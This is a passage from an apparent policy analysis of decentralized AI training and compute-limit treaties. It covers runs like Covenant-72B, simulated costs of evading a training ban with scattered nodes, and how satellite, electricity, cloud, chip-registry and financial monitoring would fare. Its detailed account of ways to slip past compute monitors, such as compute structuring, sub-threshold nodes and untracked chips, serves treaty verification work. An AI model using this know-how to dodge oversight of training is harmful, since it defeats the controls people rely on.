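| WinoGrande | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

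Covenant-72B beat K2 on three of the seven tests and LLaMA-2-70B on two, with about 13 percent less compute than K2 and 43 percent less than LLaMA-2-70B. Lidin and colleagues caution that the comparison is not fully controlled, since the models differ in their data, training recipes and amounts of text. They attribute Covenant-72B's lower scores to these differences rather than to the slow network, but the differences could also explain its higher scores. LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023, and developers have since become much better at selecting training text. The scores therefore don't establish that decentralized training left performance unharmed.

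These results make a severe loss of quality unlikely, but they don't rule out a moderate one, equivalent to wasting perhaps a quarter of the compute. Measuring the loss would require training the same model on the same data in a single data center, and Lidin and colleagues report such comparisons only for small models.

The chat version of Covenant-72B, which received further training, also had mixed results. It scored 26.3 percent on a test of competition mathematics, higher than the chat versions of K2 (19.1) and LLaMA-2 (10.7). On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, it scored 55.0 percent, lower than K2 (69.8) and LLaMA-2 (63.2).

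### Runs that smaller machines can join

Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-2 from QwQ-32B, an open model that had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning. Outside contributors only had to generate answers for further reinforcement learning, which they could do on consumer graphics cards. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) reports that the outside machines did about four and a half times as much computing as the training cluster. Sending them new weights took 14 minutes on average. Validators checked samples of the returned work and expelled contributors who had cheated.

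After two weeks of experiments, the model scored 78.8 percent on a 2024 mathematics competition, up from 76.6, and 67.8 percent on a programming test, up from 66.1. Its ability to follow instructions declined slightly. The run worked well as a test of the infrastructure, but the gains were small. Jaghouar and colleagues think a starting model with less prior reinforcement learning would have improved more.

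Epoch AI counts more than 800 nodes in this run, but the developers thank 18 contributors by name. Even if that list is incomplete, many contributors must have brought dozens of machines each. The number of nodes in a run can therefore be a poor guide to how many people know about it.

Pluralis Research has come closest to pretraining on ordinary people's computers. According to Epoch AI, the company has used its method of splitting a model between nodes to train two models, one with 8 billion parameters and another with 7.5 billion, the second through a network of volunteers. Both are about a tenth the size of Covenant-72B. The volunteer run is the best public evidence that people with modest hardware can pretrain a model together, but nobody has yet demonstrated this near the scale of the largest runs.

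### What became of the projects

Prime Intellect went back to centralized training for its next model, INTELLECT-3. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for any one token. The company started from an existing open model, GLM-4.5-Air-Base, instead of pretraining its own, according to the model's public information page (Prime Intellect, *INTELLECT-3*). It then applied reinforcement learning on 512 H200 chips. By 2026 the company's business was mostly services. Sacra's market research profile, *Prime Intellect*, describes a marketplace for renting chips from many providers and a managed training service that opened to all customers in May.

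Nous Research kept its network but scaled back its ambitions for a time. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, it announced a move "from provability to performance". It planned to run smaller experiments to find a better training recipe, and to fine-tune a 36-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company ByteDance. It still planned to pretrain larger models later.

No larger run among many owners seems to have followed Covenant-72B by early December 2026. The year's largest open project, Marin, instead uses chips from a single donor, the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). One donor is evidently easier for an open project to work with than many small owners. In September, Marin, which publishes its code, experiments and training logs, started training a model with 535 billion parameters,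 23 billion of them active, on 18 trillion tokens. That requires about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B and well above the level at which the MIRI draft bans training.

### Several sites under one owner

Large companies also train across several sites, but for different reasons. A single location may not have enough electricity or cooling, and *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that these limits are pushing the biggest clusters beyond individual data centers. NVIDIA has trained Nemotron-4, a 340-billion-parameter model, across two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart. NVIDIA's single-site comparison run used 3,072 chips, more than 20 times the average number used in Covenant-72B's updates.

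These companies can install much better connections. The data-center operator WhiteFiber has joined two clusters of H200s that stand 52 miles apart. The link's capacity is 111.2 Tbps (StorageReview, *WhiteFiber’s Project Redwood Links Two H200 Clusters Into One 111.2 Tbps Supercluster*), about a million times the upload speed in Covenant-72B's test of the exchange. Success over such a link is weak evidence that training would work across small sites with ordinary internet service. A single owner can also use identical hardware everywhere, keep the nodes running, and do without rewards or checks against cheating. A treaty evader with many small sites would share the advantages of single ownership, but its connections would be closer to Covenant-72B's.

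### Distance from the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest models of the day, such as xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* implies that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is also roughly 1,000 times as much as Covenant-72B, a decentralized run that was still in training when Epoch AI made its estimate. If the frontier has since kept growing at its usual rate of about fivefold a year, the gap is now closer to 5,000-fold.

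Epoch AI also estimated that Covenant AI's network ran at 9 × 10^17 operations per second, about 300 times slower than a leading data center. That speed seems too high for the network. It roughly equals the combined peak 8-bit speed of the average number of active chips, while the amount of text per round implies that the successful contributors achieved only about 7 × 10^16 useful operations per second. On that basis, the data center was more than 4,000 times faster.

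The compute used in the largest decentralized training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, four times as fast as at the frontier. Epoch AI calculates that these runs would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held, but does not expect this because the organizers would struggle to gather enough chips. Recent growth has been much slower. Compute rose only eightfold between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, which finished 13 to 16 months later, a rate of five- to sevenfold a year and little faster than the frontier. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but the fastest growth may have come while the runs were still tiny. The compute figures do not yet support the argument in Brukhman (2026), *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, that a third competitor is closing in on the United States and China.

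These projects are probably limited by the supply of chips whose owners are willing to contribute them, not by bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates that stronger compression would have allowed a run with about 64 times the compute of INTELLECT-1 over the same connections, and that overlapping communication with training would have added another factor of four. Together these would permit about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, although nobody has tested the combination at that scale.

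Epoch AI looked at two precedents to estimate how many chips a decentralized training network might attract. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second at its peak. A training network of that speed could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network uses about $30 billion of equipment, and the same investment in AI chips could support a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Neither precedent transfers easily to AI training, since Folding@home could divide its work into small independent jobs for home computers, and Bitcoin miners invest because they expect a profit.

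Under a treaty, how close a decentralized run comes to the legal limit matters more than how close it comes to the frontier. A network as fast as Folding@home would exceed the MIRI limit 20-fold and the limit in *Building the Pause Button* twofold, while remaining far behind the leading companies of 2025. Covenant-72B would have reached the MIRI limit if its training had run for a little more than twice as long.

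### Tens of owners, each with a server

The largest decentralized training runs had fewer participants and more expensive hardware than the thousands of home computers that popular accounts often describe. INTELLECT-1 had 30 providers, and Covenant-72B had at least 70 contributors, with fewer than 25 active at a time on average. Each participant needed a server that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

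The main obstacle for home users is memory. A contributor to a 72-billion-parameter model has to store 864 gigabytes of weights and optimizer data, at 12 bytes per parameter. A high-end gaming card has 32 gigabytes, so 27 of them would only just hold it. Bandwidth is a smaller obstacle, since Covenant-72B's contributors could manage with 110 Mbit/s for uploads and Epoch AI puts a typical home connection at 60 Mbit/s.

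Organizers also have good reason to prefer a few large nodes, because adding replicas makes training less efficient. Epoch AI estimates, from a rough extrapolation, that a run with 10,000 nodes would need six times as much compute as a centralized one to get the same result. Covenant AI accepted at most 20 contributions per round, even when more people were active.

These runs also had no technical need for many owners. About 135 B200s contributed to an average round of Covenant-72B. They are equivalent to about 300 H100s, which would have cost roughly $10 million at 2025 prices. A company with that much money could have bought all the servers itself and placed them at 17 sites. Covenant AI recruited strangers because it wanted to show that open participation could work.

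## How much hardware and how many sites a banned run would need

A developer who wanted to break a training ban could gather chips from many willing owners or buy them. Epoch AI has estimated how much computing power independent owners might pool, and Rahman has simulated what a single buyer would need. On Rahman's figures, the buyer could break a ban at 10^24 FLOP with two small nodes costing under $2 million. Breaking one at 10^26 FLOP would take thousands of nodes and billions of dollars, and the model would be much weaker than expected for the compute used.

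### What willing owners could supply

In principle, chips are plentiful. Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025. The largest data centers each held about 300,000, less than 2 percent of the total. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that capacity has been growing 3.3-fold a year, so the total may now be around 50 million. Much of this capacity is outside the leading companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and Google's and Meta's AI labs together used less than half of the world's supply in late 2025.

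One ten-thousandth of the world's 2025 stock of AI chips could reach 10^24 FLOP, enough to break the strictest proposed ban, in about a week. This assumes that each H100-equivalent performs 10^15 useful operations a second and ignores losses from slow connections. Epoch AI thinks a significant fraction of the world's chips could be idle for long periods, but expects decentralized projects to get access to only some of them. Owners may be unwilling to lend their idle chips to strangers.

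Epoch AI looked to Folding@home and Bitcoin as precedents, which suggest ceilings of about 2 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^27 FLOP, respectively, for a decentralized training run. Matching Folding@home's peak speed would take only about 2,400 H100s at 10^15 operations per second each, or roughly 150 nodes at the registration threshold. The higher ceiling rests on a rough estimate that replacing the Bitcoin network's capacity would cost $30 billion, which Epoch AI calculated by scaling one mining company's building costs to the size of the whole network. AI training has not yet offered contributors a profit like Bitcoin's.

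From these precedents, Epoch AI concludes that decentralized networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold and train models with 50 to 5,000 times as much compute as in 2025. It expects this to sustain the current growth for another three to six years. But at the 20-fold annual growth it reports, runs would reach 50 times the 2025 compute in 16 months and 5,000 times in less than three years. The projects would therefore run out of chips well before the five and a half years they need to catch up with the frontier, even if they attracted as much investment as Bitcoin.

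Epoch AI has other reasons to doubt that decentralized runs will reach the frontier this decade. The richest companies have little reason to train over home internet connections, because they can build more efficient data centers, so decentralized training is left to smaller firms. Low-communication methods would also put a decentralized run somewhat behind a centralized one of the same size. Governments are also limited by the number of chips they have. In *Pooling Europe's compute*, a study for the research organization RAND, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) estimate that Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation in early 2026, compared with 1.4 million in the United States. Distributed training would let European countries combine those chips for one large run, but it would not increase the total.

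All these estimates assume that pooling is legal. Under a treaty like MIRI's, states would have moved the larger clusters into declared facilities, and an organizer could hardly advertise for contributors or pay them openly. An illegal volunteer network would therefore probably be much smaller than Epoch AI considers possible. It could still be large enough for a banned run, since the proposed bans start far below the frontier. Epoch AI also expects decentralized projects to limit how far regulators can control models by watching large data centers.

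### An evader who buys the hardware

Rahman assumes a well-funded developer who buys all the hardware, so the run needs no volunteers. Each node stays below the registration threshold in the MIRI draft, and monitors are actively looking for the nodes. The nodes communicate over ordinary 100 Mbit/s internet connections with a delay of a tenth of a second. The simulation covers only pretraining, the hardest stage to distribute.

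The developer has 740 days, or about two years. This limit comes from an argument about when a long run stops making sense. If chips, algorithms and budgets are all improving, a developer who starts later with better ones can overtake a developer who started early. The longest sensible run is

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending, expressed as continuous rates. Recent growth has been 1.37-fold, 3-fold and 3.5-fold a year, which gives about four and a half months. For a world under the treaty, Rahman assumes growth of 6, 50 and 3 percent, after corresponding with the team that drafted it. Slower progress makes it worthwhile to train for much longer, so the treaty would itself give evaders a reason to be patient.

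A long run also gives monitors and informants more time to discover it. Rahman argues that the conclusions would hold under a six-month limit, and that the simulated runs would still exceed the relevant thresholds by wide margins. This can't be true of the cheapest runs. Six months is a quarter of the simulated time, so the two-node run would reach only about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, well below the MIRI ban's threshold. Even the simulation's seven-node run, which costs $6.3 million, would fall slightly short. A faster run is still affordable, but it needs at least four times as many nodes.

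### Raw, local-equivalent and quality-adjusted compute

The simulator uses three measures of compute, and most of the disagreement over what a scattered run could achieve depends on which one is meant. Raw compute is the number of operations the chips perform in training the model. Local-equivalent compute is the smaller number that would have had the same effect in a single data center:

C_local = C_raw × η

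Here η is an efficiency factor between 0 and 1, the product of four others:

- The synchronization factor accounts for nodes drifting apart while they train alone. It equals 1 − α log₁₀(H), where H is the number of inner steps and α falls as models grow. For a model with 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so 50 inner steps leave an efficiency of 0.91. Across the simulated runs, this costs between 2 and 10 percent.
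- The compression factor accounts for the detail that nodes lose when they shrink their updates before sending them. Rahman sets it at 0.99 for 150-fold compression, based on the results of Covenant-72B.
- The replica factor accounts for the penalty from averaging the work of many nodes. It ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15 and is the largest loss in most of the runs.
- The activation factor accounts for the harm from compressing activations when several nodes share one model. In all other runs it is 1.

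Quality-adjusted compute makes one more correction:

C_quality = C_local × χ

The factor χ (chi) compares the run with one that splits its compute optimally between model size and training text. The usual rule, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, is about 20 tokens per parameter. A small node has little memory, so it can hold only a small model. An evader with a lot of compute then has to overtrain that model, feeding it more and more text with less benefit from each additional token. C_quality is the amount of compute that a well-planned run in one data center would need to produce an equally good model.

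Developers sometimes overtrain small models deliberately, because a small model is cheaper to run. Rahman therefore considers the quality adjustment too pessimistic where the overtraining is modest. That is a fair point about the simulated 10^25 FLOP run, which trains a model on seven times the recommended amount of text. In the 10^26 FLOP run, the ratio is 51, which no developer would choose just to make a model cheaper to run.

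### Node counts and costs

The table gives the cheapest simulated run that reaches each target in local-equivalent compute. The raw figures follow from dividing local-equivalent compute by η.

| Target (FLOP) | Nodes | Hardware cost | Raw | Local-equivalent | Quality-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 2.7 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
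| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

These costs cover chips, servers and the equipment that connects them, but leave out buildings, staff and electricity. Electricity would add about 5 percent over two years, if each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts and a kilowatt-hour costs ten cents. The figures also predate the memory limit in MIRI's revised definition, which Rahman expects to raise the cost of the 10^25 run by about half.

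The draft treaty counts operations, so an inspector would count the raw operations in a run. The 34-node run would use nearly three times the limit under a ban at 10^25 operations, although its model would be no better than one trained in the ordinary way with 6.4 × 10^24.

The runs in the first two rows are cheap enough that cost would stop very few serious developers. The third is a much larger and more expensive undertaking. Going from 34 nodes to 4,706 raises the cost 124-fold but the quality of the model only about threefold. Another of Rahman's runs, with 625 nodes and $441 million of hardware, reaches a quality-adjusted 1.2 × 10^25, which is more than half the figure for the largest run at less than an eighth of the cost.

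The jump in cost seems to come from slower computation. The published figures imply that each chip in the largest run performs only about a fifteenth as many operations per second as a chip in the smaller runs, presumably because the nodes share a model over slow connections and the chips spend most of their time waiting for data. The efficiency factor does not explain the jump, since it is slightly higher in the largest run (0.39) than in the 34-node run (0.37), probably because the nodes in the largest run exchange data more often and stay closer together.

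The estimates depend heavily on connection speed. For 10^25 FLOP, Rahman finds that an evader would need 16 nodes and $13 million at 1 Gbit/s, but 3,082 nodes and $2.8 billion at 10 Mbit/s. At 100 Mbit/s, scattering the hardware costs about three times as much as keeping it together. Since a node costs close to $1 million, its owner could easily pay for a faster connection than the simulation allows. The $3.8 billion estimate for 10^26 FLOP is therefore probably too high, although Rahman gives no figure for a run of that size at higher speeds.

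MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the institute's recent papers calls the costs "unappealing, but not prohibitive" for those with reason to build advanced AI. The smaller runs would be easier to pay for than this suggests, and the largest would be more difficult, since it would take about 75,000 H100-equivalents, around 60 percent of what Andersson Lipcsey and Negele count in all of Europe. Illicit purchases on nearly this scale do seem to happen. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. But they did so without a treaty that tracks chips, and the shipments still showed up in customs statistics.

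### How far the simulation can be trusted

Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 replicas and 16 billion parameters. The two-node run is well within the tested number of replicas. The 34-node run has about twice as many replicas as were tested and a model ten times as large, which is a moderate extrapolation. The 4,706-node run is so far outside the tested range that its figures are little better than order-of-magnitude estimates.

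Rahman treats Covenant-72B as a successful test of the simulator at a larger model size. The run is good evidence that strong compression works and that chips can stay busy over slow links. It is much weaker evidence about the replica penalty, the most important factor, because each update combined the work of only about 17 contributors.

Two studies from the second half of 2026 used many more replicas, though with tiny models. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues trained a 178-million-parameter model with up to 128 replicas on a fixed amount of text (*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, 2026). With 128 replicas, the loss with DiLoCo was 16.5 percent higher than in ordinary training. A variant that evens out the averaged update, so that a few strong directions cannot dominate it, reduced the gap to 9.7 percent.

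Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026), in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, obtained a larger improvement by replacing AdamW inside each node. With 96 replicas of a 512-million-parameter model, the loss was 12 percent higher than in ordinary training when both used AdamW, but only 2.1 percent higher when both used an optimizer called SPlus. Another optimizer did better than SPlus in ordinary training, and the 96-replica result with SPlus was 3.9 percent worse than the best ordinary run in the study.

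A rough conversion based on the scaling law of Charles and colleagues implies that a 12 percent increase wastes about 90 percent of the compute, and a 3.9 percent increase a little more than half. In Rahman's simulation, an evader with 101 nodes loses about three-quarters, which lies between the two. But the AI model in the simulation is hundreds of times larger than the one in the experiment, and the penalty shrinks with size. With 64 replicas, Belilovsky and colleagues measured an increase of 3.1 percent for SPlus at 178 million parameters and 1.4 percent at 512 million. An evader using the newest methods might therefore need fewer nodes than the simulation suggests, at least for runs with up to about a hundred nodes, though no experiment has yet tried thousands.

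Epoch AI's estimate of the same penalty is also lower. It starts from the finding that going from one node to eight does as much harm as cutting compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 nodes need about six times the compute of a centralized run. Rahman's simulation gives a 6.6-fold penalty at just 625 nodes, where Epoch AI's rule would give 3.5-fold. The simulation also includes losses from compression and infrequent synchronization, but these explain only a small part of the difference. Both estimates draw on the experiments of Charles and colleagues, so those experiments evidently can't settle which estimate is right. If Epoch AI's rule is closer to the truth, a run that needs 625 nodes in the simulation would need about half as many.

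Other assumptions favor the evader. The simulation assumes that all nodes finish their work at the same moment, though existing methods handle late ones fairly well. More seriously, it assumes that the evader never runs out of fresh text. Rahman acknowledges this and writes that the largest runs would need tens of trillions of tokens, but the published figures imply far more. The 10^26 run trains a 180-billion-parameter model on 51 times the recommended amount of text, which is around 200 trillion tokens, more than ten times what the open project Marin is using for a 535-billion-parameter model. The evader would have to repeat the same text many times, and the model would probably be worse than even the quality-adjusted figure suggests.

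Splitting a model between nodes adds further uncertainty. Under pessimistic assumptions about the damage from compressing intermediate results, quality-adjusted compute at 2,000 nodes falls by 49 percent. Rahman maintains that node counts and costs do not depend on how one converts a higher loss into wasted compute. This seems doubtful, because the replica factor is itself such a conversion.

These problems mostly affect the largest runs. Even if a run needed two or three times as many nodes, a small company could still reach 10^24 FLOP, and a medium-sized one could reach 10^25.

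### The largest run and the frontier of late 2026

The quality-adjusted figures don't support Rahman's conclusion that distributed training below every monitoring threshold could produce models as capable as the current frontier. After adjustment, the 10^26 FLOP run would be equivalent to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, a 2023 model, though the new run would benefit from newer training methods. According to Epoch AI, the largest known run is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 24 times the adjusted figure. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* thinks 10^27 FLOP is plausible for the biggest models of 2026, which would be almost 50 times the adjusted figure.

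However, many of the year's best models used less than that. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each, including some that advanced the frontier, and many took far less. McCandlish made the statement as Anthropic published Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which disclosed the company's record of pretraining loss and discussed using loss as a basis for limits. Rahman's largest run would fall short of those Claude models by less than a factor of five.

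In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed out that the Anthropic figure includes reinforcement learning and called it bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" means the strongest models could have used more. Nesov guesses that one of them, Fable 5.0, might have taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that training an equally good model with the latest methods would still take about 10^26 FLOP. If so, even the $3.8 billion run would fall well short of the best models.

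The comparison also assumes that the evader can train as efficiently as Anthropic, which is unlikely for an outsider. This matters less over time, because methods spread and improve. Rahman expects software efficiency to keep growing by 50 percent a year even under the treaty. After ten years, the same compute would achieve about 58 times as much, so a 34-node run would be worth nearly 4 × 10^26 FLOP at today's efficiency, close to Grok 4's training compute. Such a run cannot match the frontier now, but the MIRI agreement is meant to last for decades if necessary, and a fixed registration threshold would protect less every year.

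### A node is not an owner

We can't infer the number of owners in a banned run from the 34 nodes or the 4,706 in the simulation. The treaty counts chips in the same place as a single cluster, so 34 nodes below the threshold would have to be in 34 separate places. But one company with $31 million could own the equipment at all of them.

Companies already plan to spread training across multiple sites. In Epoch AI's example of a legal 10-gigawatt run, a single company owns the run and spreads it across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each drawing at least 300 megawatts. The run would use millions of chips, far more than any evader in the simulation.

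At the other extreme, each of the 34 nodes could belong to a different owner, who would have to put in about $900,000 of hardware and accept the legal risk. Such a run would resemble Covenant-72B, but with roughly twice as many nodes in each update. The chips, connections and finished model could be the same as in a run with a single buyer, where everyone else at the 34 sites would be an employee or a supplier. But each of the 34 owners would have paid for part of the run, and any of them could withdraw a node or report the others.

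## What monitors would lose and what they would keep

A treaty body could also search for the run without waiting for one of those owners to come forward. It could use satellite images, electricity records, cloud companies' customer data, and records that track chips and money. Splitting a run into small nodes makes the physical searches nearly useless. Records of who bought the chips remain much more useful, but they would have to be almost complete to catch the smaller runs.

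### Heat, buildings and electricity

Outsiders can learn a lot about a large data center. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* uses satellite images, regulatory filings and a model of the cooling equipment to estimate that one Google site in Nebraska holds about 199,000 H100-equivalents and supplies them with 237 megawatts. Thermal images can also show whether a site is running. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a thermal image with a resolution of 3.5 meters that shows where heat escapes from a 700-megawatt Bitcoin mine.

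The best visual clue is the cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, which usually requires cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, and a cooling tower would be unusual on a building that small, since only 3 percent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have one. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents needs only air-cooled chillers of the kind used by hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

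Joshua Clymer's automated classifier for satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures, but these show only the outside of a building, and a state can close its airspace to them.

Electricity records stop being useful at about the same size. A data center draws nearly the same power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. Few sites draw a steady 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above that level, alongside smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. At 100 kilowatts, the United States alone has millions of business customers with similar demand. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*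 (2025), by Scher and Thiergart, estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. At that rate, a node at the MIRI registration threshold of 16 H100s would draw about 21 kilowatts, or about as much as 17 households.

Scattering therefore hides the largest runs from satellites and utilities. Rahman's simulated run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 75,000 chips, which in one building would draw at least 75 megawatts, more than seven times the level at which satellite searches become reliable. But the 544 chips in the 10^25 run would draw only around half a megawatt even in one room, so satellites would probably miss them whether or not they were scattered. Scattering gives this evader legal cover, because a room with 16 unregistered chips does not plainly violate the treaty, as a room with all 544 would.

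Scher and colleagues rate how useful each method would be to one state checking on another. The columns give cluster size in H100-equivalents, and a dash means little or no use.

| Method | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Very | Somewhat | – | – |
| Electricity monitoring | Very | – | – | – |
| Inspections | Very | Very | Very | Somewhat |
| Chip supply-chain records | Very | Very | Very | Very |
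| Black-market monitoring | Very | Very | Very | Very |
| Tracking through chip firmware | – | – | Somewhat | Somewhat |

These are judgments rather than measurements. The last column describes clusters at the registration threshold, so nodes below it would be at least as hard to find.

Scattering the nodes creates one new trace, because they exchange updates over the public internet. But Rahman considers monitoring internet traffic a very weak way to detect a training run.

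### Cloud records and compute structuring

An evader who rents chips leaves records with the cloud company. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of monitoring and controlling chips, and lists the use of these records among the methods available to regulators today. Providers already log the number and type of chips, the hours of use, the power draw and the network traffic for billing and maintenance. In cooperative settings, software has used such data to recognize AI training with 95 percent accuracy. Nobody has systematically tested it on customers trying to evade it.

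One company's records show only part of a run that several companies host. Ansari cites a RAND analysis of BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. In theory, its developers could have passed the run off as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP. Kryś and colleagues expect this tactic, called compute structuring, to be difficult to detect unless cloud companies share information. They also think work on customer identity checks is moving too slowly. A 2023 US executive order provided for such checks on foreign customers, but another order revoked it in January 2025.

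Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, are more optimistic. They assume that fewer than ten companies can host frontier training, that these companies know who their customers are, and that they report large jobs to one another or to a regulator. Their method has three steps:

1. The provider sorts jobs by total operations, operations per second, and bandwidth between machines. A job that exceeds all three limits counts as training, and one that exceeds only one or two counts as potential training.
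2. For each customer, the system adds up the suspicious jobs that ran one after another. It also adds up those that ran side by side and exchanged more than a set amount of data.
3. If the combined total exceeds the legal threshold, or the combined speed would be enough to train a frontier model within three or four years, inspectors look into the customer.

Seferis and Fist argue that disguising a job can only add activity, because training still needs the same operations. Dividing a run into consecutive jobs does not help the evader, since the total stays the same. Parallel jobs have to exchange updates, and Seferis and Fist expect this traffic to stand out even at a thousandth of its usual level. They concede that the method would fail if developers could train parts of a model almost independently and combine them at the end. It would also be less reliable if a run could be split into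 a hundred jobs, each a hundredth of the size.

This argument isn't backed by experiments, and it works much better for high thresholds than for low ones. The speed limit would have to be about 10^18 operations per second, or roughly 1,000 H100s, to keep a 10^26 FLOP run from finishing within three years. Few customers rent that many, so inspectors could check them all. For a ban at 10^24 FLOP, the same rule would flag anyone renting about ten H100s. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because so few companies can pay for frontier training, but that reason doesn't apply at the lower threshold.

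Better compression also makes the data limit harder to set. The experiments they discuss cut communication about 500-fold, and the SparseLoCo test with 15 inner steps cut it about 1,800-fold compared with sending full 32-bit gradients at every step. The remaining traffic is still far from zero, but a limit low enough to catch it would also catch more customers whose machines exchange data for ordinary reasons. The method covers only rented chips, so an evader who buys the hardware, as in Rahman's simulation, would never appear in these records.

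### Sales records and chip registries

Chips are easier to follow than buildings because so few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that monitors could track new chips from the factory to a declared facility, whatever size of cluster the treaty allows. Monitors would then have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also think that such chain-of-custody checks could work even if developers split training across small clusters. They treat satellite images, inspections for hidden clusters and financial audits only as supplements.

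Existing chips are the weak point. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think monitors could trace many of these too, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have moved between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

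A million missing chips would be enough for 13 runs like Rahman's largest, or about 1,800 like the one with 34 nodes. To rule out a single 34-node run by counting alone, a registry would have to account for 99.997 percent of all chips. A less complete registry could still expose buyers who acquire hundreds of chips without a plausible use for them. But Rahman warns that a run can combine different types of chips, so an evader could supplement tracked hardware with older chips that no registry covers.

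The MIRI draft is fairly lenient on small holdings. It forbids owners to break up a cluster to avoid registration, but it calls only for "reasonable efforts" by states to monitor sales and detect new clusters. Scher and colleagues chose this wording partly because they expect few loose chips to remain once states have cataloged the larger clusters. But the smallest banned run needs only 32 chips, so even a small remainder could be enough for one.

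The search for small clusters would also be slow. Scher and colleagues want clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents monitored on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. They allow two years for clusters between 16 and 100, although Article V of their own draft gives states 120 days to find them all. Rahman's evader also needs two years to finish a run.

### Location checks built into chips

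Some proposals would have chips prove their location. In the method Ansari describes, a trusted server sends a chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds can be at most 300 kilometers away. A network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Rahman argues that location checks on enough chips would rule out scattered training. Monitors could track down the nodes, and a large group of chips that stopped answering would arouse suspicion.

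This probably overstates how precise the checks would be. Timing can show that a chip has left the country, which makes it useful against smuggling. But ordinary network delays blur the measurement, so the checks would only narrow the search for a node to an area hundreds of kilometers across. Monitors would still need sales records or a tip to find the address.

Location checks also require suitable hardware. Ansari reports that H100s already have security features that could support them. Rahman counters that many chips now in use lack the necessary firmware and will remain a gap in monitoring until they wear out. Scher and colleagues suggest bundling location tracking with security updates, but acknowledge that owners could decline to install them.

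A related proposal would limit how fast chips can communicate outside an approved group. Rahman expects this to block the exchanges that DiLoCo depends on, but only a very low limit would do so. Ansari discusses a version that came out of a US government request for comment and would allow up to 1 gigabyte per second. That is 80 times the speed of the connections in Rahman's simulation, so it would not hinder a low-communication run.

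### Financial records

Large data centers are too expensive to hide from auditors. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Google's Omaha site at $9 billion. Rahman expects financial investigators to notice illicit training runs too, at least when private companies in market economies pay for them. Banks and tax authorities already look for people who split large payments to avoid reporting rules, and they could look for chip purchases split up in the same way.

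That is convincing for Rahman's $441 million run with 625 nodes, but much less so for the $1.6 million run with two. If 34 separate owners each bought one node for $900,000, every purchase would look like an ordinary business expense. Baker and colleagues add that companies can forge the documents auditors rely on, although forgery is harder when employees can safely report it.

### How many owners a monitor would have to watch

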